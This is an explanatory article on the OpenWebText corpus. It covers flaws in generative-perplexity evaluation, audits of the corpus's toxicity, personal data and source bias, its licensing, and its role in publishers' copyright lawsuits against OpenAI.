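Researchers can lower entropy without retraining by changing the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favors its most likely tokens. Pynadath and colleagues reversed the ranking of MDLM, Duo and CANDI this way, with no obvious sign of repetitive text. They recommend plotting perplexity against entropy for each model over many temperatures, then comparing the models at equal entropy or equal perplexity. In their comparison, Duo did best at the entropy of real OpenWebText, and CANDI did best at its perplexity.

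The method also needs an estimate of H, which nobody can measure directly for long texts. Researchers substitute unigram entropy, calculated from how often each token occurs within a sample. Real text from OpenWebText has a unigram entropy of about 5.5, far above the true H. Its generative perplexity is about 17, whose logarithm is 2.8, and H can be no higher than that because KL cannot be negative. Pynadath and colleagues only need the two measures to put models in the same order, which they argue is a reasonable approximation.

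### Good scores for incoherent text

In *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, Franca and Tong (2026) built four training-free generators for which that approximation fails. One of them, Periodic-400, repeats the 400 most common tokens in OpenWebText, in order of frequency, until it has produced 1,024 tokens. The output begins with punctuation marks and words such as "the", "to" and "of", and is identical every time.

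| Source of the text | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real OpenWebText | 17.1 | 5.48 | 1.000 |
| CoBit-M (diffusion) | 19.3 | 5.39 | 0.307 |
| Periodic-400 | 19.6 | 5.93 | 0.004 |
| Plaid (diffusion) | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.896 |
| Autoregressive model | 35.3 | 5.58 | 0.925 |
| MDLM (diffusion) | 110.5 | 5.64 | 0.827 |

MAUVE compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of real ones, and its best possible score is 1. Periodic-400 has better generative perplexity than all but one of the twelve trained models in the test. Its unigram entropy is higher than that of real text because each sample contains 400 different tokens in roughly equal numbers. Its true entropy H is zero because it can produce only one text.

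GPT-2's ability to copy probably explains much of the score. A sample runs through the list about two and a half times, so some 60 percent of its tokens repeat a sequence that GPT-2 Large has already processed. Another generator uses repetition more directly, drawing 512 random tokens and then copying them. Its score of 40.8 is only a little worse than the autoregressive model's.

Real language models show a milder form of the problem than Periodic-400 does. CoBit-M had the lowest generative perplexity of the trained models, but it came last among them when Franca and Tong averaged each model's ranks on six comparisons with real text. Its samples were far more alike than real documents are. With more steps, its generative perplexity fell below that of human writing, but its output became less like OpenWebText. The autoregressive model had the best average rank despite an unremarkable generative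 perplexity.

Franca and Tong suggest combining language models that judge the quality of individual samples, statistics that check variety, and measures such as MAUVE that compare whole collections. Each has weaknesses. Three of the four judge models they tried put all the nonsense generators below every trained model, but the fourth rated so many pairs as ties that its ratings were of little use. Nine human judges, who saw only the first 35 words of each text, rated two diffusion models above real OpenWebText. With 300 comparisons in all, that result is too uncertain to mean much, and such short openings don't test whether a model can sustain a long text.

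### Faults of the metric and faults of the corpus

A different corpus would not solve this. Franca and Tong repeated the trick on LM1B, where a nonsense generator using a list of 64 tokens scored 29.4, a better (lower) score than the 56.9 for human-written LM1B text.

Deschenaux and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, attributed more of the problem to OpenWebText. They adjusted how several models choose tokens, mainly by penalizing tokens that a text had already used often. Their own diffusion model then scored 17.0 at a unigram entropy of 5.46, close to the 15.2 for real text at the same entropy. An autoregressive model matched real text, and they found that such adjustments could even surpass it. They concluded that the result "calls into question the validity of OpenWebText" for judging how well small models write. The experiment is stronger evidence against the score than against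 the dataset, because a few sampling rules were enough for small models to match human text on both score and entropy, and similar rules would presumably work with other web text and the same scorer.

Some limitations come from the corpus itself or from its pairing with GPT-2. The method of Pynadath and colleagues assumes that the scorer represents the data well, but Karpathy's fine-tuning result indicates that GPT-2 fits OpenWebText only approximately. Web pages also provide no correct answers for checking freely generated text. For their main comparison, Deschenaux and colleagues therefore used TinyGSM, a set of 11.8 million synthetic math problems with solutions written as Python programs. They ran the programs that each model wrote for a set of test problems and counted the correct answers. The autoregressive model solved 62.6 percent, while their best diffusion model solved 57.0 percent,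 even with about 8,000 steps per answer. This difference would have been hard to predict from the OpenWebText scores. However, a model's results on school math problems are little evidence of whether it can write an article.

### OpenWebText beside the corpora of 2026

OpenWebText is now tiny compared with the datasets used to train general-purpose models. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes the data for Marin, an open project to train large language models. It began with 152 open datasets containing 25.25 trillion tokens, roughly 2,800 times as many as OpenWebText, though the two counts use different tokenizers. Removing passages that overlapped with test questions eliminated 13.66 billion tokens, more than OpenWebText contains.

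Methods for choosing text have also changed. OpenAI and the Brown students accepted a page if a few Reddit users had voted for it. Marin's team sorts documents into 200 groups, based on 40 topics and five levels of quality. Held and colleagues decided how often to train on each group by training more than 1,000 small models on different mixtures and using their test results to predict which would work best.

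## What audits and lawsuits have shown about the text, 2020 to 2026

OpenWebText's page on Hugging Face has headings for personal information, biases and known limitations, but the only text under each is the placeholder "More Information Needed". Outsiders have since described much of what the page leaves out, and publishers suing OpenAI have studied similar recreations of WebText for evidence.

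### How much of WebText it contains

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues made the closest comparison of WebText and OpenWebText in *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020). They had access to the full text of WebText, which OpenAI had not published, but not to the web addresses of its pages. They searched for pairs of documents with a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.9, measured on five-character sequences, and found matches in OpenWebText for at least 2.3 million WebText documents, about 29 percent.

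The true overlap in pages is probably higher, because 0.9 is a strict similarity threshold and the two teams extracted text differently. If one program keeps 400 characters of captions and menus around a 3,000-character article and the other drops them, the similarity is only about 3,000/3,400, or 0.88, and the pair doesn't count as a match. Even so, OpenWebText is better described as a second sample drawn by nearly the same method than as a copy of WebText.

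### Toxic text

Gehman and colleagues scored both corpora with Perspective API, a commercial program that estimates how likely a text is to be "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable". They counted a document as toxic if it scored 0.5 or more. When three of them judged 100 OpenWebText documents by hand, they agreed with the program 88 percent of the time.

By this measure, 2.1 percent of OpenWebText is toxic, or roughly 170,000 documents, compared with 4.3 percent of WebText. OpenWebText's lower rate is surprising because OpenAI had blocked links from a list of sexually explicit and otherwise offensive subreddits (Reddit's topic communities), and the Brown students did not report doing so. Perspective's other labels complicate the comparison.

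| Share of documents scoring 0.5 or more | OpenWebText | WebText |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Severe toxicity | 1.4% | 4.1% |
| Profanity | 2.5% | 4.1% |
| Sexual content | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| Insult | 3.3% | 5.0% |
| Identity attack | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| Threat | 5.5% | 4.2% |
| Flirtation | 7.9% | 4.3% |

OpenWebText does worse on the last three. WebText's figures are also oddly uniform, with almost as many documents rated severely toxic as toxic. One possible explanation is that a block of documents scores high on everything, perhaps because the text is garbled or in a format the program handles badly. Gehman and colleagues did not explain the difference, so it is weak evidence that GPT-2 was trained on twice as much abusive text as models trained on OpenWebText.

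Perspective has known biases too. It tends to overrate the toxicity of African American English and of sentences that merely mention a minority, and it can miss politely worded hostility because it relies on swear words.

In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) flagged a far higher share of OpenWebText's documents, 16.5 percent, which was the largest share in the ten corpora they compared. But they used a different classifier, ran it on each sentence separately, and counted a document if at least one sentence was flagged, which makes longer documents more likely to be counted. If a classifier flagged 0.6 percent of all sentences at random, a 30-sentence document would have a 1 − 0.994³⁰, or 16.5 percent, chance of containing at least one flagged sentence, and a 10-sentence document would have a 5.8 percent chance.

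Elazar and colleagues flagged 5.75 percent of documents in C4, a corpus that Google made from Common Crawl. Length alone could explain the difference from OpenWebText, whose median document is nearly three times as long as C4's, but Google had also removed pages containing words from a list of obscenities. Relative to the amount of text, offensive terms are slightly rarer in OpenWebText than in OSCAR, a Common Crawl corpus without such a word filter.

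### Unreliable news and banned forums

Gehman and colleagues also traced where the documents came from, using published ratings of news sites and archived Reddit posts. At least 272,000 (about 12 percent) of the 2.3 million documents they had matched between the corpora came from news sites of low or mixed factual reliability. Lower-rated sites also tended to have a larger share of toxic pages.

At least 212,000 OpenWebText documents, about 3 percent, had been posted to subreddits that Reddit later banned or "quarantined" (restricted access to). GPT-2's own training data included at least 40,000 pages shared on r/The_Donald and 4,000 shared on r/WhiteRights. The OpenWebText documents from banned or quarantined subreddits were on average substantially more toxic than the rest, but a link from such a forum does not prove much about a single page, because the same forums also link to ordinary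 news. All these counts are minimums because the ratings and the Reddit records are both incomplete.

Toxic text in the training data affects what a model writes. Gehman and colleagues gave the smallest GPT-2 the first halves of sentences from OpenWebText and generated 25 continuations of each. When the opening was harmless, at least one of the 25 was toxic 48 percent of the time. Further training on about 150,000 of OpenWebText's least toxic documents lowered this rate to 23 percent, while the same amount of training on its most toxic documents raised it to 77 percent.

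### Duplicates, personal data and test questions

Elazar and colleagues found no exact duplicates in OpenWebText. In OSCAR, they found that 38 percent of documents were duplicates and that one login notice appeared 1.8 million times. They looked only for exact copies, so their result cannot show how well the Brown students had removed near-duplicates.

They also noticed an unusual number of documents exactly 100,000 characters long. The builders had cut longer texts into pieces of that size, so a very long page appears in OpenWebText as several documents.

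Elazar and colleagues searched for personal data by looking for character patterns typical of email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet). They checked 100 matches of each kind by hand and scaled down the totals to exclude the estimated share of false matches. For phone numbers, 87 of the 100 were genuine, so they estimated that 533,000 of the 612,563 matches were real.

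| Type | Matches | Genuine in the hand check | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 367,464 | 99% | 364,000 |
| Phone numbers | 612,563 | 87% | 533,000 |
| IP addresses | 130,426 | 54% | 70,000 |

OpenWebText contains about one email address for every 21,000 tokens, nearly the same rate as C4, so Reddit's votes did not filter them out. Many of the email addresses and phone numbers must belong to businesses or public offices. But the search did not cover names, home addresses or medical details, which have no fixed format, and nobody knows how many real phone numbers it missed.

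It is still unclear whether OpenWebText contains questions from common tests. Elazar and colleagues searched for 82 test sets in four larger corpora, including The Pile, but not in OpenWebText. Half of OpenWebText's documents also appear word for word in The Pile, which includes OpenWebText2, but test questions in The Pile could have come from its many other sources. Anyone who trains on OpenWebText and reports results on public tests has to repeat the overlap check that Radford and colleagues did for WebText.

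### What a karma filter selects

A Reddit score records what Reddit's users liked. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) cites survey figures from 2016 in which 71 percent of those users were male, 59 percent were between 18 and 29, 43 percent were liberal and 19 percent were conservative.

Reddit users strongly favored news. Gururangan and colleagues counted about 116,000 OpenWebText documents from the BBC, 115,000 from The Guardian, 89,000 from The Washington Post and 88,000 from The New York Times. Nine of the ten largest sources are news organizations, all of them British, American or Canadian. The ten together supply just over a tenth of the corpus, while one percent of its 311,000 web domains, or about 3,100 sites, supply three-quarters. OpenAI's own list for WebText puts Google, the Internet Archive, Blogspot and GitHub ahead of The New York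 Times. Many pages on those four sites are not articles, and the Brown students' article extractor and minimum length may have removed more of them.

This selection affected more than the models trained directly on the corpus, because OpenAI later used WebText as an example of good writing. For GPT-3, it trained a classifier to tell trusted collections from ordinary Common Crawl pages, then favored the pages that resembled the trusted ones. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter with OpenWebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books as the trusted text, and applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers.

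Articles from larger schools and from richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, but each effect was modest. Doubling the median home value in a school's ZIP code was associated with a one-percentage-point rise in the average score, and all the school and area characteristics together explained only 14 percent of the variation. Subject matter made a larger difference, with opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scoring about 35 points higher than pieces about food.

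Gururangan and colleagues used the filter to score 9,900 articles from reliable news sites and 7,700 from unreliable ones. They found no significant difference between the two groups' scores, so the filter did not measure accuracy. These results reflect the three trusted collections combined, so they do not show how much of the bias comes from Reddit.

The argument for the karma filter is still that it was an easy way to improve on raw Common Crawl, which is full of boilerplate, computer code and pornography. Gururangan and colleagues accept that every corpus needs some selection, but they object mainly that builders seldom justify theirs. It is unclear how much the votes themselves improved the text, since removing duplicates, short pages and non-English pages also cleaned it a lot. The votes did not make the text unusually civil. Gehman and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.1 to 3 percent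 of online content is abusive, and OpenWebText is well inside that range.

### What the license covers

Hugging Face lists OpenWebText under CC0, the Creative Commons dedication that gives up all rights in a work. That label does not make the articles free to use. In the fuller notice, Gokaslan and Cohen state that they "do not own any of the text" and apply CC0 only to the "actual packaging".

A user therefore receives only whatever rights the dataset's two creators had in selecting and arranging the documents. The BBC, for example, still owns the copyright in its articles. To copy them lawfully, a user needs the BBC's permission or an exception in copyright law, such as fair use in the United States.

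Owners who object can write to the creators and to Hugging Face, identifying themselves, the work and the material to be removed. The creators promise to remove the affected sources from the next release, and Hugging Face promises to update its copy. OpenAI had offered a similar contact address for WebText. Removal does not affect copies that people have already downloaded or models already trained on them. Owners may also struggle to find their material, because the Hugging Face version contains only the text, with no web address, author or date.

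### WebText in the lawsuits against OpenAI

Publishers who sue OpenAI cannot inspect its training data before filing, so several have relied on OpenAI's list of WebText's 1,000 most frequent domains and on public recreations of its datasets.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. It cited the domain list, on which its site ranks fifth, and counted its pages in OpenWebText2. The Intercept sued in February 2024, alleging that recreated versions of WebText and Common Crawl contained "thousands" of its articles (*Complaint*, 2024). In June 2024, the Center for Investigative Reporting (CIR), which publishes Mother Jones and Reveal, filed the most detailed of the three complaints (reproduced by HackerNoon, 2024).

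| Publication | Where the plaintiffs counted | Web addresses |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | OpenAI's list for WebText | 333,160 |
| The New York Times | OpenWebText2 | 209,707 |
| Mother Jones | OpenAI's list for WebText | 16,793 |
| Mother Jones | Joshua Peterson's "OpenWebText" | 17,019 |
| Reveal | Joshua Peterson's "OpenWebText" | 415 |
| Mother Jones | A public recreation of C4 | 26,178 |

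The "OpenWebText" in CIR's complaint comes from Joshua Peterson's project, which is separate from Gokaslan and Cohen's corpus. Peterson, under the name "jcpeterson", published one of the first scrapers in February 2019. CIR needed a recreation because OpenAI's list gives only totals for each domain, while Peterson's data identifies individual pages. CIR attached the lists of its articles as exhibits.

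The totals for Mother Jones differ by 1.3 percent, which is good evidence that Peterson reproduced OpenAI's method of collecting links. This does not show that any particular article was in WebText, because Gehman and colleagues could match fewer than a third of WebText's documents in another recreation of the same size.

The number of web addresses listed for a site can also differ from the number of its documents in the training data. OpenAI's list has 333,160 entries for The New York Times, nearly four times the number of Times documents in OpenWebText, although WebText and OpenWebText are about equally large. OpenAI may have counted links before cleaning, or the newspaper's paywall may have blocked many of the Brown students' downloads. Only OpenAI's records could settle this. The recreations are useful to plaintiffs mainly at the start of a case, when a court considers whether the allegations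 are plausible and the defendant does not yet have to hand over documents.

### Missing names and copyright notices

CIR and The Intercept also objected to how OpenAI extracted the text. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 forbids removing an author's name, a title or a copyright notice from a work when there is reason to know that doing so will enable or conceal infringement. Owners can bring such a claim without registering their copyrights, and registration is expensive for a site with thousands of articles. The Intercept asked for at least $2,500 per violation.

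CIR tried to show the removal by experiment. A data scientist working for its lawyers ran Newspaper, one of OpenAI's two extraction programs, on three Mother Jones and three Reveal articles. The output was nearly identical to the originals but lacked the copyright notices and, in most cases, the authors and titles. Dragnet, the other program, gave similar results for Reveal but failed on Mother Jones. Newspaper can also extract authors and titles, which weakens the test. The data scientist used the setting that leaves them out, assuming that OpenAI had done the same.

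Judges have disagreed about whether such removal harms a publisher enough to justify a lawsuit. In November 2024 Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed a case against OpenAI by the news sites Raw Story and AlterNet. According to Nieman Lab, she thought their real grievance was OpenAI's unpaid use of their articles, not the missing information. In April 2025 Raw Story asked the court to reconsider (Raw Story, 2025).

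Judge Jed Rakoff took the opposite view in The Intercept's case and let part of it proceed. He reasoned that removing the information injures the same property interest as copyright infringement, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Intercept Media, Inc. v. Open AI, Inc* (2025). The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World reports that The Intercept has since filed a second amended complaint, adding claims that ChatGPT's answers abridge its articles. CIR filed its own second amended complaint in July 2026, according to MLex's *Center for Investigative Reporting files amended US complaint against OpenAI* (2026).

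Gokaslan and Cohen also used Newspaper, so a copyright owner could make a similar argument about OpenWebText. But the owner would have to prove that the two students, who openly invited removal requests, had reason to know they were helping infringement.

### Fair use

Two rulings by federal judges in California in June 2025 addressed training on copyrighted text, though both cases concerned books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He added that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

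Neither ruling binds other courts or settles OpenWebText's legal status. Its pages were on the open web, unlike Anthropic's pirated books, although some publishers' terms of use may have forbidden copying. A student who trains a small model on it for research has a fairly good argument for fair use under both decisions. Hosting the corpus is legally riskier because the host distributes complete articles to the public, and neither judge had to decide whether distributing such a dataset is fair use.

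### Rebuilding the corpus today

The method used to build OpenWebText in 2019 depended on free access to Reddit's data, which ended in 2023. In April, Reddit announced that it would charge large users of its API. In May it cut off Pushshift, the archive that had supplied the links for OpenWebText, and later restored access only for Reddit's moderators. Older Pushshift files still circulate, so a programmer can recover the links from before 2023, but many of the linked pages have changed or disappeared. Extending the corpus to newer posts would require an agreement with Reddit, which now sells data access to companies such as Google and OpenAI.

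The Common Pile, which EleutherAI and partner institutions released in June 2025, avoids both Reddit and the copyright problem. It contains 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, old books, government documents and computer code, all in the public domain or under open licenses. The team, which included Gokaslan, trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it. They performed about as well as Meta's early Llama models of the same size, which were trained on unlicensed text. The Common Pile can't replace OpenWebText in research that needs a close match to GPT-2's training data, because it has little of the commercial journalism that Reddit's users liked to share.
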